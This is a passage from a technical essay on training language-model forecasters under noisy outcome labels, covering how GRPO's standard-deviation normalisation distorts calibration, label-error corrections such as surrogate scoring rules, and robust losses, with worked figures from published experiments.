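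Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming that the data contain anchor points, which are cases whose true label is certain. If some questions have $q = 0$ and others have $q = 1$, the limits become exact, with $e_0$ equal to the lowest $r$ and $e_1$ equal to 1 minus the highest. Menon and colleagues propose this estimator. They note that the model must be flexible enough to fit $r$ properly, and they recommend using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum, which a single outlier can distort.

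The assumption is natural for photographs, since a clear picture of a cat is certainly a cat, but much less natural for forecasts, where a question is worth asking because its outcome is uncertain. If the most predictable questions in a dataset still have a 3% chance of surprise, the estimator will count that 3% as resolver error. Adding questions with certain answers wouldn't necessarily help. A resolver will rarely make a mistake about whether a country still exists next month, so the error rate on such questions would underestimate the rate on questions about obscure tender notices and sanctions lists, where mistakes are common. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) acknowledges that requiring known anchor points is "a bit strong", and adds that error rates which vary from case to case can't be identified from noisy labels without a further assumption.

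The missing information therefore has to come from outside the labels, for example from hand checks like the audit by Bosse and colleagues or from several resolvers who answer the same questions independently.

### Log and Brier scores when a confident forecast meets a wrong label

Both scores lead to the same $r$, but a wrong label affects training very differently under each. Suppose an event is almost impossible, and a group of four rollouts gives it 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The event doesn't happen. The advantages depend on whether the resolver records this correctly:

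| Forecast | Log, correct No | Log, false Yes | Brier, correct No | Brier, false Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.020 | −2.303 | +0.0007 | −0.038 |
| 0.01 | +0.011 | 0.000 | +0.0007 | −0.020 |
| 0.02 | +0.000 | +0.693 | +0.0004 | −0.000 |
| 0.05 | −0.031 | +1.609 | −0.0017 | +0.058 |

For the most confident rollout, one false Yes outweighs about 117 correct labels under the log score and about 50 under the Brier score. The two scores differ more when these questions share a training run with more uncertain ones. In a group with forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the largest advantage is about 0.8 under the log score and 0.34 under the Brier score. So under the log score, a false Yes on a near-impossible event causes an update almost three times as large as an ordinary question does, while under the Brier score it causes one about a sixth as large as an ordinary question does.

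A model that reports the true probability of 2% also has more to gain from moving to 6.8% under the log score than under the Brier score. With 5% errors each way, its expected log loss on the recorded labels is about 15% above the minimum, while its expected Brier loss is about 4% above. In a short training run, a Brier-trained model might therefore stay closer to the true probability simply because moving away reduces its loss by less. Nobody seems to have tested this.

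Clipping forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 caps the log loss from a single wrong label at 6.9. With $e_0 = 0.05$, the optimum never falls below 5%, so clipping doesn't affect it and the shift remains. Clipping can also weaken propriety slightly, though in practice errors in the record matter far more. Ye and colleagues show that if the log score treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance does better by reporting zero.

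The experiments so far don't show which score works better when labels contain errors. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison, the log-trained model had the lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.057), while the Brier-trained model ranked events slightly better (AUC of 0.751 against 0.741). But all the models trained on the same labels, including any errors in them, and the small differences in overall performance changed with the random seed.

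### When the algorithm changes the target

The discussion so far has assumed that the trained model reports whatever maximises its expected reward. The training algorithm can make this assumption false even if every label is correct. The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models extremely overconfident about chance events.

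All the rollouts in a group share one label. If their forecasts cluster around 70%, a No label spreads their rewards further apart than a Yes label does, because both scores are steeper further from the label. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the updates from No labels more than those from Yes labels. But the updates from No labels are what keep the forecasts from climbing to 100%. As those updates lose relative weight, the forecasts rise, which makes the two spreads more unequal and reduces that weight further.

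Ye and colleagues give a general formula for the distorted target. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the reward across rollouts when the label is 1 and 0. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation replaces $q$ with

$$\tilde q = \frac{q/(\sigma_1+\epsilon)}{q/(\sigma_1+\epsilon) + (1-q)/(\sigma_0+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is unchanged only if the two spreads are equal, as they are in a symmetric group such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their version covers questions with any number of possible answers.

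The size of the effect is easy to work out when forecasts cluster tightly around some value $\bar p$ and $\epsilon$ is negligible. The ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is then $\bar p/(1-\bar p)$ for both the Brier and log scores, which gives

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

Suppose the true probability $q$ is 70% and the model has already learned to forecast 70%. Its target is then 84.5%. If its forecast moves there, the target becomes 92.7%, then 96.7%, and so on towards certainty. A forecast equal to the true probability is stable only when $q$ is 50%.

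Ye and colleagues stress that the distortion doesn't always look like overconfidence at first. If the true probability is 70% but the forecasts currently cluster around 30%, the formula gives a target of 50%, which is too cautious. They prove that the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution when the more likely answers also have the smaller reward spreads. Otherwise, the target can be flatter or shift probability from one answer to another.

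In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used a toy model so that they could compare its forecasts with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random true rate between 0 and 1, and drew each yes-or-no answer at that rate. In place of a language model, they used a table that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. After training with ordinary GRPO and a log-score reward, the model answered 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category with a rate above it.

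In the second experiment, they trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of a gene-editing study. Each question was whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells, and the test used genes whose suppression was not covered in training. They compared GRPO with two other reinforcement learning methods: PPO, which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts.

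| Method | ECE, toy | ECE, genes | AUC, toy | AUC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Accuracy only measures whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, and it barely differs between methods. All four reached 75% in the toy experiment and 67% or 68% in the gene study, so a team that tracked accuracy alone would miss the problem. AUC falls because a model that answers only 1% or 99% can't distinguish a 60% event from a 90% one. Random error in the record, by contrast, would preserve the ranking of those events. The GRPO figures for the gene study come from late in training, after its validation reward had started to fall, and stopping earlier would have given better figures.

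Theory predicts the near-identical results for RLOO and GRPO without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

The division came from mathematics, where it was a reasonable default. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO still maximises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, so a model that always answers correctly is still optimal. In forecasting, however, identical questions can have different correct answers, and the division gives some of those answers more weight than others.

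### The same test on real events

Ye and colleagues tested the division on a forecasting agent that searches for news before it answers. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, with 16 rollouts per question and date, and ran it with and without the division under both scores. The test consisted of 3,188 forecasts on later events, most with more than two possible answers. Their Brier score ranges from 0 to 2.

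With the log score as the reward, the model's Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. With the Brier reward, the figures were 0.763 and 0.673. The log-reward comparison is the better evidence because unusable answers, which each received the worst possible score of 2, were about equally rare in both runs, at 10 and 13. Under the Brier reward, the model gave 121 unusable answers with the division and 3 without it, and these account for roughly half of the gap in scores.

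When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, removing the division still significantly improved both scores, whichever reward they used. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The division mostly harmed calibration, making forecasts overconfident in these runs. Their theorem doesn't quite cover this setting because it assumes that every rollout has the same evidence, whereas each rollout here ran its own searches.

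Turtel and colleagues also left out the division, and they dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty makes the model give up some accuracy in its probabilities to stay close to its old answers.

Errors in the record can make the division more harmful. With perfect labels, the division at least pushes forecasts towards the more likely answer. But with $e_0 = 0.01$ and $e_1 = 0.15$, an event whose true probability is between 50% and about 58% has an $r$ below 50%, so the division would push its forecast towards zero even though the event is more likely than not.

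### Arithmetic problems with random answers

An experiment from an Oxford thesis appears to show that chance alone can ruin training. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and kept those with answers between 25 and 75. He trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways:

- In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the true answer.
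- In the randomised version, he treated the answer as a probability. A problem with the answer 60 received the label 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, and the reward was the squared error against that label.
- In the format-only version, the model received a reward just for laying out its answer correctly.

Levy then measured how often the model gave the original answer. The regular version did so about 75% of the time and the format-only version about 67.5%. Of the first two randomised runs, one ended up closer to the regular version and the other closer to the format-only version, so he repeated the experiment with more random draws. After 512 examples, the randomised version averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. He concluded that outcome labels were usually worse than no labels.

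These labels had no resolution errors, so the squared-error reward had its optimum at the original answer. But Levy had left GRPO's division in place. In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, he says he regrets this and believes it weakens his outcome-based results. The division would push the answer from 60 towards 100, which counts as wrong here, so it could explain why the randomised version did worse than format-only. Levy didn't run the experiment without the division, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the division and how much from chance.

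Chance makes learning slower. One label for an event with a 60% chance of happening has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so it takes about 2,400 labels to reduce the standard error of their average to one point. A single label giving the true probability would provide the same information. Levy's model had only 512 examples, so it might have learned poorly even with the right algorithm.

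Another result from the thesis doesn't fit the account of overconfidence. Levy gave models access to old versions of Wikipedia articles and trained them on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The models settled on 50% for every question, although the division should have pushed them towards 0% or 100%. Levy attributes this to noisy outcomes, but the models may also have found too little useful information to do better.

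His most successful runs used Polymarket prices instead of outcomes as the target. This removes most of the chance from the label, since a price of 60 cents stands for a 60% probability. But it doesn't remove resolution error, because traders are paid according to how the market settles. An accurate price therefore approximates $r(x)$, including any mistakes traders expect the resolver to make.

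## Scoring rules that correct for known error rates

A team that knows $e_0$ and $e_1$ can convert a learned forecast back into the probability of the event:

$$q(x)=\frac{r(x)-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

If 5% of true "yes" outcomes and 5% of true "no" outcomes are recorded wrongly, correcting a forecast of 6.8% for these errors gives 2%. But a model learns $r$, the probability of a recorded "yes", only approximately, and the same formula turns a forecast of 4% into −1.1%, which is not a valid probability. Putting the error rates into the training score instead lets the model learn $q$, the probability of a true "yes", directly.

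### Backward and forward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a replacement score that gives the right answer on average, whatever mistakes the labeller happens to make. Let $S(p,y)$ be the original score and $\tilde S(p,z)$ the replacement. Averaged over the resolver's possible mistakes, the replacement has to equal the original score, both when the event happened (first line) and when it didn't (second line):

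$$(1-e_1)\,\tilde S(p,1)+e_1\,\tilde S(p,0)=S(p,1),$$
$$e_0\,\tilde S(p,1)+(1-e_0)\,\tilde S(p,0)=S(p,0).$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

$$\tilde S(p,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1)-e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},\qquad \tilde S(p,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,0)-e_0\,S(p,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

Substituting the solution into the left-hand side of the first equation confirms it. The coefficients of $S(p,0)$ are $-(1-e_1)e_1$ and $+e_1(1-e_1)$, which cancel. The coefficients of $S(p,1)$ add up to $(1-e_1)(1-e_0)-e_1e_0$, which equals $1-e_0-e_1$ and cancels the denominator, leaving $S(p,1)$. The second equation works the same way. So for any forecast, the average replacement score on the recorded labels equals the average original score on the true outcomes. If $S$ is strictly proper, the best forecast is therefore $q$.

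Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes and called it backward correction, because it goes back one step through the process that corrupted the labels. They paired it with forward correction, which keeps the original score but changes the forecast before scoring it. If the model reports $p$, the resolver should record Yes with probability

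$$f(p)=e_0+(1-e_0-e_1)\,p,$$

so forward correction scores $f(p)$ against the label. With 5% errors each way, it treats a forecast of 90% as a forecast of 86%. The expected score is best when $f(p)=r$, which is true only at $p=q$.

Backward correction has a stronger guarantee than forward correction. It recovers the whole expected score, so it can also estimate how well a forecaster would have done on perfect labels. Forward correction only guarantees that the forecast with the best expected score is the right one.

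### Surrogate scores

Liu and Chen (2018) brought the backward formula into forecasting in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. They wanted to reward human forecasters when only a noisy substitute for the truth is available, and they called $\tilde S$ a surrogate scoring rule. It is undefined when $e_0+e_1=1$, but it still works when the error rates add up to more than 1, because it then in effect flips each label.

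Take a forecast of 90% and 5% errors each way. The ordinary Brier loss, where lower is better, is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The surrogate losses are

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.01-0.05\times 0.81}{0.9}\approx-0.034 \quad\text{for a Yes label},$$
$$\frac{0.95\times 0.81-0.05\times 0.01}{0.9}\approx 0.854 \quad\text{for a No label}.$$

The corrected squared error can be negative because it offsets the extra loss from wrongly recorded outcomes. Of the events that happen, 5% are recorded as No, and the forecaster loses 0.854 on each of these although the forecast was good. The small negative loss on the other 95% brings the average to exactly what correct labels would give, $0.95\times(-0.0344)+0.05\times 0.8544=0.01$.

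The correction increases variance. The gap between the two possible scores grows by a factor of $1/(1-e_0-e_1)$, here from 0.80 to 0.89. The variance of a single surrogate score is about 65% higher than with perfect labels for an event with a 90% chance, and four times as high for one with a 98% chance. If both error rates were 40%, the gap would grow fivefold.

There is a simpler way to write the same rule. Replace the label $z$ with a stretched label

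$$\hat z=\frac{z-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1},$$

which is 1.056 for Yes and −0.056 for No when errors are 5% each way. The surrogate score is then $\hat z\,S(p,1)+(1-\hat z)\,S(p,0)$, and the average of $\hat z$ over comparable questions is $q$.

This form also shows how surrogate scores relate to proxy scoring rules. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) describes both. A proxy scoring rule scores a forecast directly against an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, such as the average of other people's forecasts, adjusted away from 50%. It doesn't require estimating error rates, but it does need an estimate that really is unbiased. The stretched label is one such estimate if the error rates are right.

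Weather forecasters have the same problem, since observers can miss a tornado or report one that didn't occur. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) points out that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. Ferro proposes "error-corrected" rules that are unbiased in the same sense. He adds that changes in the quality of observations can hide changes in forecasting skill. A language model's score could improve between two test sets just because the second had a better resolver.

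### Which correction to train with

For the Brier score, the choice between forward and backward correction hardly matters. The forward loss is $(1-e_0-e_1)^2(p-\hat z)^2$. The backward loss is $(p-\hat z)^2$ plus a term that depends on the label but not on the forecast, and this term disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Without division by the standard deviation, the two corrections therefore give the same advantages up to a constant factor, which is 0.81 when both error rates are 5%. If error rates differ between questions and the team knows them, forward correction gives less weight to questions with unreliable resolvers.

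For the log score, the two behave very differently. Take the earlier group of rollouts that gave 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5% to a nearly impossible event. The advantages of the most confident rollout are:

| Log score | Correct No | False Yes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.020 | −2.303 |
| Backward | +0.149 | −2.432 |
| Forward | +0.019 | −0.265 |

Forward correction removes most of the penalty for a false Yes, because it scores a forecast of 0.1% as 5.1%. Even a forecast of exactly zero loses only 3.0. Backward correction slightly increases the penalty for a false Yes and compensates with a larger bonus for every correct No. These balance out over many questions, but the bonus grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. A model trained on a run of similar questions that all resolved No can therefore keep increasing its reward by becoming more certain. Clipping the forecasts limits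 this, but forward correction looks like the safer choice for the log score.

Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images support the same conclusion. In one, they trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object after mislabelling 60% of the examples in certain classes, for instance by labelling trucks as cars. It reached 57.6% accuracy without correction, 75.2% with backward correction and 84.5% with forward correction. They suspect that backward correction is harder to optimise, since both methods have the same optimum given unlimited data.

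Forward correction doesn't stop a model from memorising wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2023) argues that noisy data have a minimum achievable loss, so a training loss below it suggests overfitting, and proposes a floor on the loss. A floor is harder to set for forecasts because the minimum also includes the randomness of the outcomes. For the Brier score, the minimum is the average of $r(1-r)$, which nobody knows in advance. Memorisation should matter less in the forecasting runs that show the model each question only once.

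### Why right-or-wrong rewards need less correction

In mathematics and coding, the same error rates do much less damage. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) analyses a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. If it makes 5% errors each way, a correct answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05, where a perfect checker would give 1 and 0. If half of a group's answers are correct, subtracting the group's average gives expected advantages of ±0.45, compared with ±0.5 for a perfect checker. The errors multiply every advantage by the same factor, $1-e_0-e_1$, where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the two error rates, and a slightly higher learning rate would offset this.

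Probability forecasts need the correction because it moves the optimum. A higher learning rate leaves the optimum in place, so for the 2% event it would only take the model to 6.8% sooner.

One complication with right-or-wrong rewards arises when training also penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, as many runs do. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a weaker reward signal then has less influence relative to the penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. Turtel and colleagues dropped this penalty, so this problem wouldn't affect their forecasters.

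The other complication is unequal error rates. If a model can only answer Yes or No, the chance that its answer is graded incorrectly depends on whether the event happened, not on whether the answer was correct. With $e_0=0.01$ and $e_1=0.15$, answering No gives the model a higher expected reward unless the event is at least 58% likely. Natarajan and colleagues derive this threshold and show that weighting the two kinds of mistake differently moves it back to 50%.

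### When the assumed rates are wrong

In practice the error rates are estimates, and the interval from Bosse and colleagues' audit ran from 1.6% to 9.8%. Suppose a team corrects for 5% errors each way, but the true rate is 2% or 10%. The model then learns:

| True probability | True rate 2%, no correction | True rate 2%, corrected for 5% | True rate 10%, no correction | True rate 10%, corrected for 5% |
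|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.073 |
| 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.073 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| 0.60 | 0.596 | 0.607 | 0.580 | 0.589 |
| 0.90 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.820 | 0.856 |

A correction for a 5% error rate is too weak if the true rate is 10%, but it still brings every forecast closer to the truth. If the true rate is 2%, the correction is too strong. It pushes forecasts away from 50% until most are further from the truth than before, and it sets the forecast to zero for every event with a chance below about 3%. Where the forecast isn't set to zero, the correction helps only if the true error rate is above about 2.6%.

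For rare events, correcting too much also does more harm than correcting too little. Say the true error rate is 2% and an event has a 3% chance. Without correction, the model learns to forecast 4.9%, which raises its expected log loss by 0.004. With a correction that assumes a 5% error rate, its forecast drops to the minimum allowed. If that minimum is 0.1%, the expected log loss rises by 0.073, about 17 times as much. A team that is unsure of the error rate would do better to assume one near the bottom of its interval.

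A single overall error rate also hides the difference between $e_0$ and $e_1$. If $e_0$ is 1% and $e_1$ is 15%, a 60% event has an $r$ of 51.4%, and correcting for a 5% error rate in each direction only raises the forecast to 51.6%. The same correction lowers the forecast for a 2% event to zero.

Error rates that differ by topic cause a similar problem. Suppose the resolver makes 2% errors each way on prominent questions and 10% on obscure ones, and the team corrects every question for the average, 6%. Without correction, events with a 10% chance would get forecasts of 11.6% if they are prominent and 18% if they are obscure. With it, they get 6.4% and 13.6%. The correction brings the average closer to 10% but slightly widens the gap between the topics. A single correction also can't fix a wrong ranking. The 60% obscure event that the model ranked below a 50% prominent one would stay below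 it, because the same increasing function applies to both forecasts. The team would need separate rates for each topic.

Natarajan and colleagues report that their methods are "fairly robust" to misspecified error rates. When they gave the algorithms rates that were wrong by up to 40 percentage points, accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the correct rates. But if the two true error rates are equal, and the two assumed rates are also equal, using the wrong value moves forecasts toward or away from 50% without moving any across it, so accuracy doesn't change. This robustness therefore doesn't extend to calibration, which is what a forecaster needs.

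No correction helps with questions that should have been annulled, so a team has to remove those first.

### Where the error rates come from

An audit is the most direct source of error rates, but the audited labels can be more useful for training. Patrini and colleagues had a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels and another 50,000 with checked labels. They estimated the error rates by comparing the checked labels with the original ones. Forward correction raised accuracy on the noisy million only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while a network trained on the 50,000 checked photographs alone reached 75.2%. Training on the noisy set with forward correction and then fine-tuning on the checked set gave the best result, 80.4%. However, checking 50,000 questions by hand would take more than 10,000 hours at the 13 minutes per question in Bosse and colleagues' audit.

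Estimating the rates from anchor points, the cases whose true label seems certain, is cheaper because it requires no checks at all. Patrini and colleagues tried this on film reviews labelled as positive or negative, after mislabelling 5% of one class and either 10% or 40% of the other. For the simpler of their two networks, the accuracies were:

| Mislabelled | No correction | Backward, known rates | Forward, known rates | Backward, estimated | Forward, estimated |
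|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| 5% and 40% | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 77.0% | 73.0% |

At the lower error rates, which are closer to those of a decent resolver, correction adds less than one point and using estimated rates loses nothing. But film reviews are usually clearly positive or negative, while future events are rarely that certain. With future events, the estimated error rates would therefore be too high and the correction too strong, which is worse for rare events than a correction that is too weak.

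Liu and Chen estimate the rates from agreement between several reports on the same questions. Let $\pi$ be the share of events that happen, and suppose three reporters have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently once the outcome is fixed. The share of Yes answers, the share of questions where two given reporters both answer Yes, and the share where all three do are

$$\pi(1-e_1)+(1-\pi)e_0,\quad \pi(1-e_1)^2+(1-\pi)e_0^2,\quad \pi(1-e_1)^3+(1-\pi)e_0^3.$$

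For example, if these shares are 32%, 27.25% and 25.73%, there are two possible explanations. Either 30% of events happened and the reporters make 5% errors each way, or 70% happened and the reporters are wrong 95% of the time. Choosing between them requires knowing whether more than half of the events happened.

Liu and Chen compared the estimates with the true error rates in seven sets of questions that people had answered, on subjects such as US state capitals and the prices of artworks. Some estimates were almost exact, but for skin lesions the true rates were $e_1=0.29$ and $e_0=0.43$, while the estimates were 0.13 and 0.29. Neither estimate was higher than the true rate in any of the seven sets. Shared mistakes would explain this pattern, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, and people who misjudge a lesion in the same way agree. Language-model resolvers that read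 the same wrong article would have the same problem. Estimates that are too low lead to too little correction, which is safer than too much.

### Tests on human forecasters

So far, researchers have mainly used surrogate scores to judge people. Liu and Chen applied them to a forecasting competition with over 1,000 participants and more than 100 geopolitical questions. They scored each forecast against a Yes or No drawn at random using other participants' probabilities, and estimated the error rates from agreement. The resulting scores were close to the participants' true Brier scores, even though the calculation didn't use the outcomes.

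Wang and colleagues used such scores to rank the human forecasters in 14 datasets without looking at any outcomes. They kept the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more) and averaged their forecasts on each question. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, the average score across the datasets was 0.225 when they chose people by surrogate score, 0.230 when they chose by proxy score, and 0.290 when they simply averaged everyone's forecasts.

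On one set of questions about art prices, surrogate-based selection did worse than the plain average, scoring 0.522 against 0.473. Three other methods, which reward forecasters for agreeing with their peers in informative ways, did about as well as the surrogate scores, at 0.221 to 0.226. Finding good forecasters is also easier than training one. A score that is slightly wrong for everyone can still rank them correctly, but a model trained on it would learn the wrong probabilities.

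The largest practical trial was part of a US defence research programme on whether published social science findings would replicate. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to forecast thousands of claims, of which the programme planned to test only about 250. Because those results would take a year or more, the team awarded monthly prizes based on surrogate scores, and reported that participation rose. The team could not yet check the scores against replications, so it compared the survey forecasts, weighted by surrogate score, with prices in its own prediction market and found a strong correlation. But the surveys and the market drew on the same pool of volunteers, so a mistaken belief that most of them shared would have appeared in both.

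## Robust losses, filtering and relabelling

Correcting a score requires knowing the error rates, and audits large enough to measure them are slow. Much of the research on noisy labels has therefore looked for methods that don't need the rates. Some change the loss so that wrong labels have less influence, and others remove, replace or soften labels that look doubtful. Most come from image classification, where a photograph of a cat has one right label. An event with a 70% chance has no right label when the forecast is made, so several of these methods distort forecasts more than the resolver's mistakes do.

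### Symmetric losses

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses whose optimum stays the same when some labels are wrong. Their condition is that a forecast's losses, added up over all possible labels, always come to the same total. With two labels, this means $L(p,1)+L(p,0)=C$ for every $p$. Suppose the resolver gets each answer wrong with probability $e$. If the loss on the true outcome is $L$, the loss on the opposite label is $C-L$, so the expected loss on the recorded label is

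$$(1-e)\,L+e\,(C-L)=(1-2e)\,L+eC.$$

Label errors shrink the expected loss and add a constant to it. So as long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, the model with the lowest expected loss on the recorded labels also has the lowest on the true outcomes.

Absolute error, $|p-y|$, meets the condition because its values for the two outcomes, $p$ and $1-p$, add up to 1. Squared error doesn't, because its total varies between 0.5 and 1. Log loss doesn't either, and its total has no upper limit. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with all three losses on mislabelled data. On handwritten digits with 60% of the labels changed, accuracy was 59% with log loss and 98% with either squared or absolute error. On film reviews, which have only two classes, flipping 30% of the labels cut accuracy from 88% to 65% with log loss or squared error, and to 74% with absolute error.

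Absolute error is a problem for forecasting because minimising it is the same as maximising the linear reward from the first section, which leads a forecaster to report certainty. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of $p$ has an expected loss of $0.7-0.4p$. If the resolver makes 5% errors each way, the expected loss becomes $0.68-0.36p$. The best forecast is 100% rather than 70% in both cases, so the errors leave the optimum unchanged, consistent with the theorem.

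The same is true of every other symmetric loss. Replacing $L(p,0)$ with $C-L(p,1)$ turns the expected loss into $(2q-1)\,L(p,1)+(1-q)\,C$, so the best forecast depends only on whether the event's chance $q$ is above or below 50%.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, help explain why. They prove that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. For squared error, the symmetric part is absolute error and the other part is $p^2-p$. The second part is lowest at $p=0.5$, so it pulls forecasts away from the extremes, and the balance between the two parts puts the optimum at $q$. Making squared error symmetric removes the second part, so the loss is no longer proper.

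The guarantee is also weaker when the two error rates differ. Ghosh and colleagues then have to assume that some model has zero loss on the true outcomes, which is impossible when outcomes depend partly on chance.

A forecaster can still be trained with a bounded loss. Squared error is strictly proper, and a single wrong label adds at most 1 to the loss. That bound was enough for squared error to match absolute error in the digit experiment, but on the film reviews it did almost no better than log loss.

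### Generalised and symmetric cross-entropy

Even for classification, absolute error has a practical drawback. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network to sort photographs into 100 categories. With absolute error, its accuracy peaked at 38.3% over 2,000 passes through the data, while the log loss reached 39.9% after seven. The log loss gives extra weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, which speeds up learning but also makes the model fit wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise is

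$$L_a=\frac{1-p_z^{\,a}}{a},$$

where $p_z$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. As $a$ approaches 0, this becomes the log loss, and at $a=1$ it is absolute error.

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) adds a second term to cross-entropy that swaps the roles of the forecast and the label. This term is a multiple of absolute error. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, with 40% of the labels changed, the combined loss raised accuracy from 78.7% to 85.3%.

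Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, studied a family of losses equivalent to Zhang and Sabuncu's and derived the forecast that minimises each one. The best forecast raises the odds of a recorded Yes to a power:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

At $a=0.7$, a value Zhang and Sabuncu used, the power is 3.3, so even with perfect labels the best forecast for a 70% event is 94%. The next table shows the best forecasts when the resolver has a 5% error rate in each direction. The two versions of symmetric cross-entropy use the weights that Wang, Ma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100.

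| Loss | True chance 60% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log or squared error | 59.0% | 68.0% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Generalised, $a=0.1$ | 60.0% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 94.8% |
| Generalised, $a=0.7$ | 77.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Symmetric, CIFAR-100 weights | 59.3% | 68.5% | 86.6% | 93.5% |
| Symmetric, CIFAR-10 weights | 94.8% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Absolute error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

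Mild sharpening helps here because equal error rates flatten forecasts towards 50%. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) show in *Being Properly Improper* that the power needed to undo the flattening exactly is the log-odds of $q$ divided by the log-odds of $r$. This power varies by question. With 5% errors, it is about 1.1 for a 70% event and 1.7 for a 99% event. With equal error rates, it is always at least $1/(1-2e)$, so setting $a=2e$ moves every forecast closer to the truth without overshooting. But this requires knowing $e$, and forward correction with the same $e$ would be exact. Tuning $a$ on held-out questions wouldn't work, because a proper score on recorded labels is best on average at $r$, and therefore at $a=0$.

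Sharpening also backfires when the resolver mostly misses events, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. An event slightly more likely than not can then have an $r$ below 50%, and sharpening with any power above 1 pushes the forecast further down.

Fewer experiments measure calibration than accuracy. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model trained on clean labels was overconfident, with average confidence 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10% of the labels changed, its average confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy, and with 40% changed, 24.3 points below. The theory predicts this flattening, though wrong labels in the calibration data also contributed to it.

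A model can be accurate and still have the distortion shown in the table above. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (Shitara and Ochiai, 2026) compared the losses on videos of 2,731 signs with 20% of the labels changed. One network identified the sign correctly in 46% of test videos with generalised cross-entropy and 45% with symmetric cross-entropy, against 36% with the log loss. But a model that assigns 95% to an event with a 60% chance still picks the more likely answer, so these gains in accuracy don't show that the network's probabilities are right.

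Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) later applied the same family of losses to language models in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They fine-tuned models on worked solutions and replaced the log loss with $-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token. This is absolute error up to a constant. One mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 22.7% to 36.5%. The change made no real difference in medical reasoning, and the log loss was better on puzzles unlike anything in the models' original training data. The paper's main results measure accuracy. If the target were Yes or No after a question about a future event, $-p$ would train the model to put all its probability on the likelier word.

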